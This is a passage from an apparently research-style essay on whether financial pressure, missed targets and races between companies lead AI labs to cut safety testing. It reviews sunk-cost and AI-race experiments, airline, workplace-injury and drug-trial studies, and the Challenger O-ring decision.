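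A separate group of 60 students was asked about a company that had the same rival and the same $1 million left to spend but had not started building. Only 10 of them would have gone ahead. Either company would be paying $1 million for an inferior plane, so the large difference must come mostly from the money already spent. Students might have thought a $1 million plane would be shoddy, so Arkes and Blumer also tried a price of $10 million for the unstarted plane. Again, 10 out of 60 said yes.

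Past spending also made people more optimistic. Students with the nearly finished plane put its chance of financial success at 41%, compared with 34% among those whose project hadn't started. If a lab's managers reacted the same way, they might overestimate how well a disappointing model would sell and be reluctant to abandon it.

A lab that has finished pretraining when a rival releases a better and cheaper model is in a similar position to the airline. It has spent most of the money, and only post-training and testing remain. Finishing the model might still be sensible, since unlike the imaginary plane it may sell for more than the remaining cost. But the aircraft experiment suggests that the lab would be tempted to finish the model even if it wouldn't sell for that much. Managers would then see a safety test that could stop the release as a threat to the whole investment, although the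 money already spent is gone either way.

These were answers to questionnaires, and nobody lost any money. Arkes and Blumer also ran a field experiment in which a university theatre gave randomly chosen season-ticket buyers a discount. In the first half of the season, people who had paid the full $15 used 4.1 tickets on average, and people with discounts used 3.3. The difference disappeared in the second half. Later evidence on sunk costs is mixed. Białek and colleagues cite one successful replication from 2021 and an experiment in which the same people showed the effect in hypothetical stories but the reverse in their actual behaviour.

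Ambiguous results may also make people more likely to keep investing in a failing project. In an experiment by Hantula and DeNicolis Bragger (1999), people decided repeatedly how much to spend on marketing a software product. Those who had first received ambiguous results increased their spending when the results turned bad, while those who had received clear results from the start did not. A disappointing run often produces ambiguous results, because a model can reach its forecast loss and still perform worse than hoped in use. A lab should find it easier to stop if it writes down before the run what score would count as failure.

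### Narrowly missed goals

A lab that misses its target can also misreport the result. Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, asked students to make words from sets of letters and then check their own work. They told some students to do their best and gave others a goal of nine words a round. Some of the students with the goal also earned money each time they reached it. The researchers could later compare each student's claims with the words the student had written.

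Students who missed a goal were more likely to overstate their score than students who had only tried to do their best. This was true even when reaching the goal earned them no money. They were most likely to cheat when they had fallen just short, perhaps because a small lie was enough and easy to excuse.

If labs behave similarly, a developer that planned for a score of 156 on a capability index is more likely to inflate its results when the model scores 155 than when it scores 140. It could report the best of several attempts, choose a favourable test setup, or submit a specially tuned version to a public leaderboard, as Meta did in 2025. All of these exaggerate the model's ability. Safety would suffer more directly if a testing team had its own target, such as finishing 40 evaluations by the release date, and counted the last few as complete when they weren't. Customers and rivals can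 rerun a capability benchmark after release, but few outsiders can check whether a lab finished its internal safety tests.

The experiment doesn't test that extension. The students told small lies about word puzzles in private, whereas many people, including lawyers, review a system card before it is published. These reviewers might catch an exaggeration, or each might assume that someone else had checked.

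### Lucky escapes

Accident researchers call a disaster that luck prevented a "near-miss". In one experiment in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), people read about a manager of an uncrewed spacecraft mission who had made several poor decisions. The decisions were the same in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or survived a serious problem only by luck. People rated the manager about as highly after a near-miss as after a success, and clearly higher than after a failure.

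In another experiment, participants directing a Mars rover learned that a severe sandstorm was very likely and that, if it hit, it had a 40% chance of wrecking the rover's wheels. Half of them also learned that the rover had driven safely through earlier storms. Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen (2011) report in *How to Avoid Catastrophe* that three-quarters of this group drove on, compared with 13% of the others. The earlier escapes had made the same risk feel more acceptable.

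Participants did not lower their estimate of the danger, so the rover's record seems to have changed how the first group felt about the risk rather than what they believed about it. A lower estimate would arguably have been reasonable, because several safe trips are some evidence that a rover is sturdy.

A lab would be in a similar position if it shortened its tests to rescue a disappointing model, released the model, and saw no harm. Managers could easily count this as evidence that the longer tests were unnecessary, even if the model had a dangerous flaw that no user happened to find. These experiments therefore support one step in the gradual drift that Rasmussen described, but they provide less evidence about why a lab would shorten its tests.

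### A race between two imaginary companies

In July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published the experiment closest to an AI race, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired people recruited online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved their company forward by 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved it by 1.5 steps. After the fifth round and every later one, the race had a 20% chance of ending, so races lasted nine rounds on average.

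In each round, each player earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 points if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 points and the Safe player got 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won a much larger prize of 100 points (£2), which the players split if they tied.

Unsafe choices could also lead to a setback that wiped out the player's earnings, but only for the winner. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe faced a 10%, 60% or 90% risk of a setback, depending on the version of the game. A winner who had chosen Unsafe in half of the rounds faced half that risk. The table gives a player's expected points over nine rounds if each player sticks to one choice throughout.

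| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Both Unsafe | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 |

When the maximum setback risk is 60% or 90%, playing Unsafe every round against a rival who always plays Safe earns less than playing Safe. But playing Unsafe in just one of the nine rounds earns a lot, because it is enough to win the race by half a step. With a 60% maximum, that single choice carries a setback risk of only 6.7% and is worth about 103 points.

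The rules also encourage recklessness in a player who is far behind. Choosing Unsafe always yields a higher payoff in the current round, and a player who is sure to lose will never suffer the setback. Armstrong and colleagues' race model also assumes, unrealistically, that a loser's shortcuts do no harm.

### What the players did

The main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs and their 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. Participants chose Unsafe in 58% of these decisions. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected fewer Unsafe choices at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but the share was 56% in both cases. They also expected people's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, and it did not.

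The researchers added the 10% version after seeing the first results. Players in it chose Unsafe 64% of the time. That rate differs from those in the other versions in a simple comparison, but not once the analysis includes other factors. The 10% version also ran on different dates with a different mix of people. Of its 97 participants, 67 were South African, compared with 24 of 105 in the 60% version. It is therefore weak evidence that a lower risk made players bolder.

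The finding in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis, which the researchers chose after seeing the data. They used logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of an Unsafe choice. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step of lead had a coefficient of −0.296 (p = 0.048), so a player one step behind would have 34% higher odds of choosing Unsafe than when level. If the chance was 50% when level, it would be 57% when one step behind. A step is quite a large gap, since opening it takes two rounds in which one player chooses Unsafe and the other Safe.

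That result barely reaches the usual 5% threshold, in an analysis that estimates many coefficients. It also depends on including each player's first choice of the game as a factor. Without that factor, the coefficient is −0.238 and no longer significant (p = 0.113). In the simpler versions, which estimate a single effect of race position for all situations, the sign is reversed, and players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, though not significantly.

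The effect of race position also depends on what the players had just done. The sums below use the coefficients from the version most favourable to the claim in the paper's title.

| Choices in the previous round | Effect of being one step behind on the odds of choosing Unsafe |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | 34% higher |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | 8% higher |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | 16% lower |
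| Both Unsafe | 19% lower |

Falling behind is associated with more recklessness among players who have just played Safe and less among those who have just played Unsafe. The difference between the two groups is significant when the rival has just played Safe (p = 0.011). Players chose Unsafe more often than Safe, so the paper's title describes the less common situation, in which the player has just played Safe.

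The rival's last move predicts Unsafe choices much better. Its coefficient is positive and significant in all four main regressions that include it (p ≤ 0.002). In the simpler ones, a player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after the rival chose Safe would have about a 70% chance after the rival chose Unsafe. However, in the model that the researchers had registered in advance, which gives every pair its own baseline, the rival's last move narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057), as does race position (p = 0.064).

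The word "drives" in the title is also too strong, and Fernández Domingos and Han themselves warn against reading these associations as causes. A player could fall behind only by choosing Safe while the rival chose Unsafe, so the players who were behind tended to be cautious and those ahead reckless. This difference might hide a real effect of falling behind, and it could explain why the simpler analyses give the opposite result.

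The researchers then modeled how strategies might spread through a population of players, and the model reproduces the rough pattern of choices across the three risk levels. Its players always choose Safe, always choose Unsafe, or start with one of the two and then copy their rival's last move. None of them considers who is ahead. The model therefore supports an explanation based on copying at least as well as one based on fear of falling behind.

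If labs behave like these players, they would be more likely to cut safety tests after seeing a rival do so than after a disappointing run. But the experiment had no equivalent of a disappointing run, because nobody fell behind by bad luck. Researchers could easily add one by taking a step away from randomly chosen players in the middle of the race and seeing whether they then chose Unsafe more often. Every pair also competed for the same prize, so the experiment can't show how much of the recklessness came from competition. To test that, some pairs could play without a prize for winning.

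### From volunteers to executives, boards and safety teams

Participants in the race earned a fixed £2 and a bonus of up to £5 for about twenty minutes of play. An Unsafe choice could make the rival lose points or the prize, but only the person who made it risked a setback. Executives at an AI lab have far more to gain or lose, have months to decide, and can take advice. If a dangerous model caused an accident, most of the harm would fall on other people, which might make some executives more careful and others less.

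Fewer experiments have studied professionals. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested advice in a working organisation that Staw and his colleague Jerry Ross had based mostly on student experiments. They found conditional support for having someone other than the original decision-maker decide whether to continue. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that past mistakes affected later escalation, and that having persisted with a bad project had a different effect from having abandoned a good one too early. A lab's response to a weak run may therefore depend on which of these mistakes its leaders remember.

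In the replication by Dhanda and colleagues, people who inherited a failing division gave it $1.4 million less than people who had chosen it. This is some evidence that boards may be well placed to stop a failing project, since they usually did not design it. But a board that approved the budget for a training run has also chosen the run, and it relies on the executives who ordered it to report how the model is doing.

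Investors may also reward persistence. *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) found in three experiments with 3,888 participants that people saw decision-makers who escalated as more trustworthy and entrusted them with 29% more money. A chief executive who must soon raise billions could therefore have a good personal reason to stand by a disappointing model, even without self-deception. A common suggestion for preventing escalation is to make managers answer for how they decide, not only for results. But FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, part of an online record of replications, lists as unsuccessful a 2021 attempt to confirm the benefit.

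The experiments are least informative about safety teams. Participants in the race decided both how fast to go and how much risk to take, whereas a lab gives much of the testing to people who don't control the release date. Those people may resist pressure from managers, or they may give in because the managers control their jobs and compute. Testing this would require an experiment in which one player sets the deadline, another runs the safety checks, and the first can overrule the second.

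## Accident, injury and drug-trial records of firms under pressure

Governments have for decades recorded much of the serious harm done by airlines, factories and drug companies. Researchers can use these records to check whether real firms become less safe when they run short of money or miss a target, in settings where far more is at stake than in an experiment. But firms don't get into trouble at random. Bad management, for example, could cause an airline both to lose money and to have more accidents, even if the losses didn't cause the accidents. Ruling out such explanations is the main difficulty in these studies.

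### Firms that run short of money

Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) followed 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin (profit before interest and tax, as a share of revenue) in the previous year, because an accident can reduce profit in the year it happens. She used a Poisson regression, which suits counts of rare events, and controlled for differences such as flight length and foreign routes. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42.

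That estimate narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. It becomes larger and more precise when Rose compares each airline only with itself in other years. This comparison rules out consistently better managers at some airlines as the explanation, but not changes within an airline, such as a rapid expansion that hurt both profits and safety. Small airlines seemed to account for most of the link, and the largest airlines showed no clear link.

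Later studies of airlines disagree. *Assessing economic performance and aviation accidents* (Pérez-Granja, Pérez-Sánchez and Pérez-Rodríguez, 2024) lists ten earlier tests, six of which found a link between profits and safety. The paper also uses quarterly data on 94 US airlines from 1991 to 2018. In a Poisson regression like Rose's, airlines that had been more profitable had more accidents, which is the opposite of Rose's result.

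The preferred model separates an airline's chance of having no accidents from the number it has otherwise. In it, profitable airlines were more likely to have no accidents, but those that did have accidents had more of them. Overall, expected accidents were highest for airlines with middling margins. The data have weaknesses, including one quarter in which an airline's recorded income was 51 times its costs. Still, they make it hard to treat Rose's result as a general rule, even for airlines. Other recent work supports Rose. Education News Canada (2024) quotes Thomas Walker, a finance professor, whose team found that cash-poor and less profitable airlines cut safety spending and had more accidents.

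Workplace injuries are much more common than air accidents, so they give researchers more data. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) matched injury records from US workplaces between 2002 and 2009 with the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation, about 22% of its assets, its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the following year. Future debt did not predict injuries, which makes it less likely that the injuries caused the debt. However, cash flow did not predict injuries once Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time, and they don't treat these results as strong evidence of causation.

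They therefore looked at three events that changed how much cash companies had, for reasons that had little to do with safety:

- A US law of 2004 temporarily cut the tax on profits that companies brought home from abroad, from 35% to 5.25%.
- The financial crisis hurt companies with large debts that happened to fall due in 2008.
- Higher oil prices gave oil companies more money to spend on their other businesses.

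In each case, Cohn and Wardlaw compared workplaces whose owners had gained or lost cash with similar workplaces whose owners had not. Their estimates imply about 2% fewer injuries where owners gained cash after the tax cut, and about 4% more where owners lost cash during the crisis.

All three tests have flaws. The two groups of workplaces in the crisis test already had different injury trends, and the oil test depends on just 19 companies. The tax result is not statistically significant in one of two models when the comparison is within industries. But the tests have different flaws and their results are in the same direction, so together they are the best evidence here that a shortage of money itself reduces safety.

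An earlier study by Filer and Golbe in 2003 found that firms with more debt committed fewer violations of US safety rules. Cohn and Wardlaw note that its sample was small, and that a firm can save money in ways that injure more people without breaking a rule. Similarly, an AI lab could run every test in its safety framework while cutting research that might have revealed a danger the tests miss.

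Lenders can also demand savings directly. They gain more power over a company when it breaks a loan covenant, which is a condition such as a minimum level of earnings. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that workplace safety worsened after companies broke covenants, and attributed this to pressure from lenders to cut costs. Breaking a covenant is more like missing a target than carrying high debt is. But companies that break covenants are usually already in decline, so it is hard to separate the effect of lenders' demands from that of the companies' other troubles.

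More money doesn't always make a firm safer, because it often comes from customers who want more output. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) studied US metal mines using about thirty years of world prices for 16 metals. A mine can't set the world price of copper, so price changes are a fairly good natural experiment. When the price of a mine's metal rose by 10%, its injury rate rose by about 1.5%, and inspectors found about 1.3% more safety violations. When prices are higher, a mine gives up more revenue for each hour it spends on training instead of digging.

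Charles and colleagues then looked at mines whose owners also mined other metals. When the price of one of those other metals rose, the owner had more cash but no extra reason to speed up work at the mine, and injuries there fell. This finding agrees with Cohn and Wardlaw's result and explains why injuries can still rise in a boom.

AI labs face the same two pressures. Chips used for safety research could instead serve customers, and the lab gives up the most revenue by not doing so when its products are selling well. A successful model could therefore lead a lab to cut safety compute. A disappointing model might free some chips because fewer customers use it, unless the lab needs those chips for the next training run.

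### Firms close to a target

Suppose a company has promised investors a profit of $100 million and can save $5 million this year by postponing maintenance. If it is heading for $97 million, postponing lets it meet the target. If it is heading for $60 million, it will miss the target anyway, and if it is heading for $120 million, it will meet the target without postponing. A manager who cares mostly about the target has a reason to postpone only in the first case. A study that tests only for a steady decline in safety as results get worse could miss this pattern.

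Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, tested whether workers are injured more often when companies are under pressure to meet analysts' profit forecasts. The sample contained 868 firms, according to MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017), and covered 2002 to 2011. OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety* reports that about one worker in 24 was injured each year at firms that met or just beat the forecasts, compared with one in 27 at other firms. That is a difference of roughly 12%. The comparison group included both firms that missed their forecasts and firms that beat them comfortably, so this isn't just a difference between rich and poor firms.

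*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) gives likely causes for the higher injury rates. Among firms that met or just beat forecasts, injuries were higher where the firm had cut optional spending, which includes training and oversight, and where employees had produced more. The link between meeting or just beating forecasts and injuries was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at firms with many government contracts, all settings where managers have more reason to notice injuries.

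This study's main problem is that it sorts firms by their final profits, after any cuts, so a firm that cut safety spending and still missed its forecast belongs to the comparison group. A firm might also barely meet its forecast because of a late rush of orders, which would tire its workers without any manager deciding to save on safety. The spending data make deliberate cuts plausible, but nobody observed the managers' decisions.

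Pressure from analysts may also improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found that firms with more analyst coverage had lower injury rates, especially where internal governance was weak, and that their managers were more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors. Managers may be tempted to cut corners to meet analysts' forecasts, but find the results harder to hide when analysts ask questions.

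Peter Madsen found a similar pattern in air accidents. His 2013 study covered 133 US airlines and 915 accidents from 1990 to 2007, according to his university, BYU. Accidents were most likely when an airline's profits were very close to its target, and 7% less likely for every 10% that profits were above or below it. He found the same pattern in 5,829 less serious incidents. Pérez-Granja and colleagues describe his findings as more accidents below the target and fewer above it, but BYU quotes Madsen as saying that risk fell in both directions.

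Madsen did not have the airlines' plans and seems to have inferred their targets from their recent profits. But profits tend to move far from their recent level in unusual years, such as those after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when airlines also changed their routes and schedules, so his result is weaker evidence about targets than it first appears. If it is right, it contradicts the simplest version of performance feedback theory, in which firms take more risks the further they fall short of their targets.

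If the findings of these two studies apply to AI labs, narrowly missing a target would be more dangerous than missing it by a lot. Similarly, in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race between labs that know each other's capabilities, a narrow lead was the most dangerous. But while postponing maintenance raises this year's profit, skipping a safety test doesn't raise a model's capability score. It saves time, so the temptation should be strongest when a lab is about to miss a release date, or when a few more weeks of engineers' work might bring the model level with a rival's.

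### What firms change after an accident

Firms have aspirations for safety as well as for profit. *Aspiration performance and railroads' patterns of learning from train wrecks and crashes* (Dahlin and Baum, 2007) examined the accident costs of large US freight railways from 1975 to 2001. When a railway's accident rate was far above or below its aspiration level, the railway benefited less from its own experience of operations and accidents and more from that of other railways.

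"Learning" here means that a railway's accident costs changed as experience accumulated, since the data don't show what anyone at the railways learned. The US government deregulated the industry in 1980 and many railways merged during the period, which could also have changed accident costs. The study doesn't address whether a commercial disappointment makes a railway less safe, but it does suggest that a firm whose safety record differs from what it expected needs good information about its rivals' accidents. In *My Accident or Yours?*, a later chapter, Dahlin and Baum emphasise the role of outside agencies that investigate accidents and publish recommendations.

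Poor results can even make firms respond more strongly to an accident. Gaba and Greve (2019), in *Safe or Profitable?*, studied how airlines changed their fleets after accidents that destroyed an aircraft. Among airlines with good safety records, those with low profits increased their aircraft sales by 55%, and those with high profits by 29%, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety*. Gaba and Greve think a scandal is more likely to destroy a weak airline than a strong one, which gives a weak airline's managers more reason to act. They also suggest that senior managers may be trying to compensate for cost-cutting elsewhere.

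Selling an aircraft also raises cash, which a poor airline needs. The study also measures changes to fleets rather than later accidents. But the explanation is plausible for AI labs. A lab with a disappointing model might respond quickly to a public scandal while cutting safety work that outsiders can't see. Someone who judged the lab by its public reactions would think it was becoming more careful.

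### Drug companies with a weak result

Drug development resembles AI training more closely than air travel does. A company spends heavily before it knows whether a drug works, and if the results are weak, it must decide whether to continue. In Phase I, the company checks the drug's safety in a small group of people. In Phase II, it looks for signs that the drug works, and in Phase III, it usually compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group. A regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then decides whether the company may sell the drug.

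In *Organizational Scope and Investment*, Guedj and Scharfstein (2004) followed 235 cancer drugs that public companies began testing on people between 1990 and 2002. They compared mature companies with young ones that had not yet brought a drug to market. The young companies were more likely to move a drug from Phase I to Phase II, but their Phase II results were much less promising, and their drugs were less likely to reach Phase III or win approval.

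The pattern was stronger at young companies with a lot of cash. This doesn't fit well with the idea that firms behave badly because they are short of money. Guedj and Scharfstein argue that the managers of a company with only one viable drug don't want to abandon it, and cash lets them continue. Managers at a mature company can drop a weak drug and move its staff to another.

Other explanations are possible. The young companies may have started with worse drugs, or sold their best ones to larger firms. Phase I trials also provide little evidence of whether a cancer drug works, so continuing to Phase II may be a reasonable way to find out. The study measures how far companies took their drugs, not how many patients they harmed, although patients who take an ineffective drug risk side effects without benefiting.

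The closest equivalent among AI labs would be a well-funded start-up whose future depends on a single flagship model. If the drug study is a good guide, such a lab will find it harder to cancel a disappointing model than a large company with many products would. The comparison applies better to the first danger, pressure to release, than to the other two, because Guedj and Scharfstein did not examine whether the young companies ran worse safety tests.

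In *P-hacking in clinical trials*, Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020) looked for signs that companies had made their results look better than they were. A trial usually counts as a success if there is less than a 5% chance of getting such a good result from a drug that doesn't work. In the US trials registry, the number of Phase III results from small companies jumped just on the successful side of that threshold, while the number from large companies did not. Small companies also had more Phase III successes than their choice of which drugs to continue would explain.

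The excess appears right next to a target, as the injuries in Caskey and Ozel's study do. It might come from companies that changed their analysis after seeing the data, or from companies that failed narrowly and never posted the result. In either case, the record would make the drugs look better to doctors than they were.

### Changed outcomes and rushed reviews

Before a drug trial begins, researchers write a protocol that specifies a primary outcome, the main result by which they will judge the drug. *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (Chan and colleagues, 2004) compared the protocols of 102 trials in Denmark with the articles that followed. In 62% of the trials, the researchers had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome. The articles were also more likely to report statistically significant outcomes in full. Not all of these trials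 had a company sponsor, so commercial pressure can't be the whole explanation.

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner and colleagues, 2008) compared journal articles with the trial results that companies had to give the FDA whether or not they published them. Journals published 37 of the 38 trials that the FDA judged positive. Of the other 36 trials, they published only 3 as the FDA had judged them and 11 in a form that made them look positive, while 22 were never published. A 2022 follow-up by Turner and others on newer antidepressants found that nearly half of the trials without positive results had been reported accurately, compared with 3 of 36 in the earlier study.

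The drug-trial studies are the clearest evidence in this section that a weak result changes what a company tells outsiders. All the trials went through the same regulator, and the published and unpublished ones differed mainly in how well the drug had done. But most of the distortion concerned how well the drugs worked, not how dangerous they were, so these studies don't show that a lab which publishes flattering benchmark scores would also leave a worrying safety test out of its system card.

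Registration helps because it makes the original plan public. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin, 2015) examined large US government-funded heart disease trials. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit on their primary outcome. After 2000, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Better ordinary treatment may explain part of the drop, since it leaves new drugs less room to do better.

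Registration alone doesn't ensure that researchers report trials as planned, however. Goldacre and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked 67 new trials in five leading medical journals against their registered plans and found discrepancies in 58. They wrote to the journals about each of the 58, but many of the letters went unpublished.

Deadlines can weaken safety checks even when the reviewers have no drug to sell. Since 1992, US law has given the FDA target dates for its drug reviews. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals piled up just before these dates. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving the most serious kind of warning.

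Companies withdraw few drugs, so the first number is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. Reviewers may also have taken until the deadline because those drugs were harder to judge. FDA staff disputed some of the data in a letter to the journal. In 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found similar surges in approvals in several countries in December, at the ends of months and before major holidays. Drugs approved at those times later had more reports of serious side effects, including deaths. A company's finances are unlikely to explain a surge before a public holiday, which strengthens the case that hurry itself causes some of the harm.

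A lab's testers may therefore become less careful near a release date, whether the model is weak or excellent. But late repairs to a weak model would leave them even less time.

### How AI development compares

Researchers could do these studies because someone outside each firm had recorded its targets, its results and the harm it did. Outsiders have much less of this information about AI labs.

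| What a researcher needs | Transport and workplaces | Drug trials | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A target on record before the result | Analysts' forecasts, or past profits as a substitute | The registered primary outcome | Labs usually keep their capability targets private |
| A list of all attempts | Airlines report their flights | Trial registries, with gaps | No public register of training runs |
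| A standard count of harm | Accidents and injuries under official definitions | Side effects, warnings and withdrawals | Some reporting duties, but no agreed rate of harm |
| An outside check | Inspectors and accident investigators | A regulator that can refuse approval | Some outside testing, but in the United States developers largely decide on release themselves |
| Enough cases | Hundreds to tens of thousands of yearly records | Thousands of trials | A handful of labs with a few major releases a year |

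An AI lab's safety framework is partly equivalent to the registered outcome of a drug trial, since outsiders can compare versions to see whether the lab has loosened a threshold. But the lab writes the framework and can amend it, often when it already knows how its next model is performing. A drug company that wants to change its primary outcome late in a trial has to explain the change to a regulator that can reject the drug.

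The small number of labs would be a problem even with perfect records. Rose had 726 yearly airline records covering about 980 accidents, and her main estimate was still borderline. If ten labs each released three frontier models a year, it would take about 24 years to collect 726 releases. By then, the labs and their models would have changed so much that we might learn little about the later releases from the early ones.

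Researchers could make faster progress by measuring safety work instead of accidents. Each lab could give its capability target to a trusted outsider before a run, then record the days of testing, the safety compute and the number of staff assigned to the model. If labs behave like the firms Caskey and Ozel studied, models that only just reached their targets would have received less testing. Thirty releases a year might be enough to detect a large difference in testing, but not one of 12%.

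## Investigations of Challenger, Columbia and the Boeing 737 MAX

Accident investigators can often trace how a missed target leads a particular person to accept a danger, because they read internal memos and question witnesses under oath. Statistics cannot show this, though they can show that firms under pressure have more accidents. The investigators of the Challenger and Columbia space shuttle losses and of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner all found an organisation that was struggling to keep a promise and carried on despite warnings. They usually had better evidence of what people did than of why they did it.

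### Challenger: more flights than NASA could manage

NASA had promoted the space shuttle as a routine and economical way to reach orbit, which meant flying often. One early plan was for a flight a week. In 1985 the shuttle flew only nine times, but NASA projected 24 flights a year by 1990. On 28 January 1986, Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing its crew of seven.

The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission on the Challenger accident, found that NASA had set this schedule without providing the resources for it. Many contract workers at the launch site worked at least 72 hours a week. Challenger needed roughly 300 parts for its last flight, and technicians took 45 of them from other shuttles. NASA held the main review for that flight while the previous shuttle was still in orbit, so the reviewers couldn't consider the damage that inspectors later found on that shuttle's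 boosters.

The Rogers Commission found that the safety workforce at Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the shuttle's boosters, was shrinking as flights increased. At headquarters, the chief engineer was responsible for safety overall and had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth.

This resembles a lab moving people away from safety work, but NASA seems to have cut safety staff because it believed it had succeeded, not because it needed them to rescue a failing project. It had declared the shuttle "operational" after its test flights in 1982, and by the commission's account, managers apparently thought that routine flights would need less checking.

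### The O-ring evidence

Morton Thiokol, a contractor, built each booster in segments and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings, one as a backup. In a 1977 test, the joint opened under pressure instead of closing, which loosened the seal. Engineers at Marshall called the design unacceptable, but NASA and Thiokol kept it. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, hot gas burned away part of a ring, though neither organisation had expected the gas to reach the rings.

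They responded by working out how much damage they could accept. In 1984 they calculated that a ring could lose at most 0.090 inches, and a test ring had sealed with 0.095 inches missing, so the margin was about 5%. In April 1985 a main ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches, although the latest predicted maximum for that type of joint was 0.070. The main ring never sealed, and only the backup ring held.

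Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, then imposed a launch constraint, which is a formal finding that a problem is serious enough to stop a launch. He waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's last. According to the Rogers Commission, the senior officials who approved launches never learned of the constraint.

Nobody had properly compared ring damage with temperature either. The day before the launch, managers looked only at flights with damaged rings, which had occurred in both cool and warm weather. When the commission added the flights without damage, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below and on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, there would have been about a 1 in 300 chance that the seven flights with damage included all four of the coldest.

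That calculation is easy for someone who already knows that cold was the danger. In 1985, engineers had another explanation for the damage. They had raised the air pressure they used to check the joints for leaks, and the higher pressure could blow holes in the protective putty. Only one of the first nine flights had damage in the joints between segments, but more than half of the later ones did. The commission's finding that nobody did the analysis is well established, but a competent analyst might not have picked out temperature.

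### The night before the launch

On 27 January, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the O-rings reached 53°F (12°C), the temperature on the coldest previous flight. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, told the Rogers Commission that he was asked to quantify his concern during that evening's teleconference and replied that he couldn't.

George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a flight, and that the rule might delay the launch until April. Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Their most senior manager asked Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to think like a manager instead of an engineer. Lund changed his mind,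 and Thiokol recommended launching.

Lund later testified that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The engineers had no such proof. Nobody told the officials who made the final decision that there had been an argument. The launch director testified that he wouldn't have launched if he had known about the 53°F limit.

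Several witnesses and the surviving documents support this account of the reversal, but the testimony about motives conflicts. Boisjoly thought Thiokol's managers were under great pressure to launch, while the senior manager said Marshall's remarks had made little difference to him. The commission concluded that Thiokol had reversed itself at Marshall's urging to accommodate a major customer. It made a weaker claim about the flight rate, saying that commitments to customers "may occasionally have obscured engineering concerns". The investigation therefore clearly shows that the burden of proof shifted to the engineers, but not that the missed flight target caused the shift.

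An AI lab could do the same without changing its safety framework. After a worrying test result, managers might ask the testers to prove that the model would cause harm, instead of asking its developers to show that it wouldn't.

### Vaughan's normalisation of deviance

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette, because after each safe flight managers believed they could lower their standards a little. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan disagreed that the managers had gambled, arguing that they broke no rules and sincerely believed each flight was an acceptable risk.

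Diane Vaughan called the process the normalisation of deviance. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history, describes it as the gradual redefinition of something abnormal as normal. Engineers found unexpected damage to the O-rings, analysed it, and concluded that the joint would still work. The next flight returned safely, which seemed to confirm the analysis and made that amount of damage the new standard. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with the new standard instead of the original design, which allowed none.

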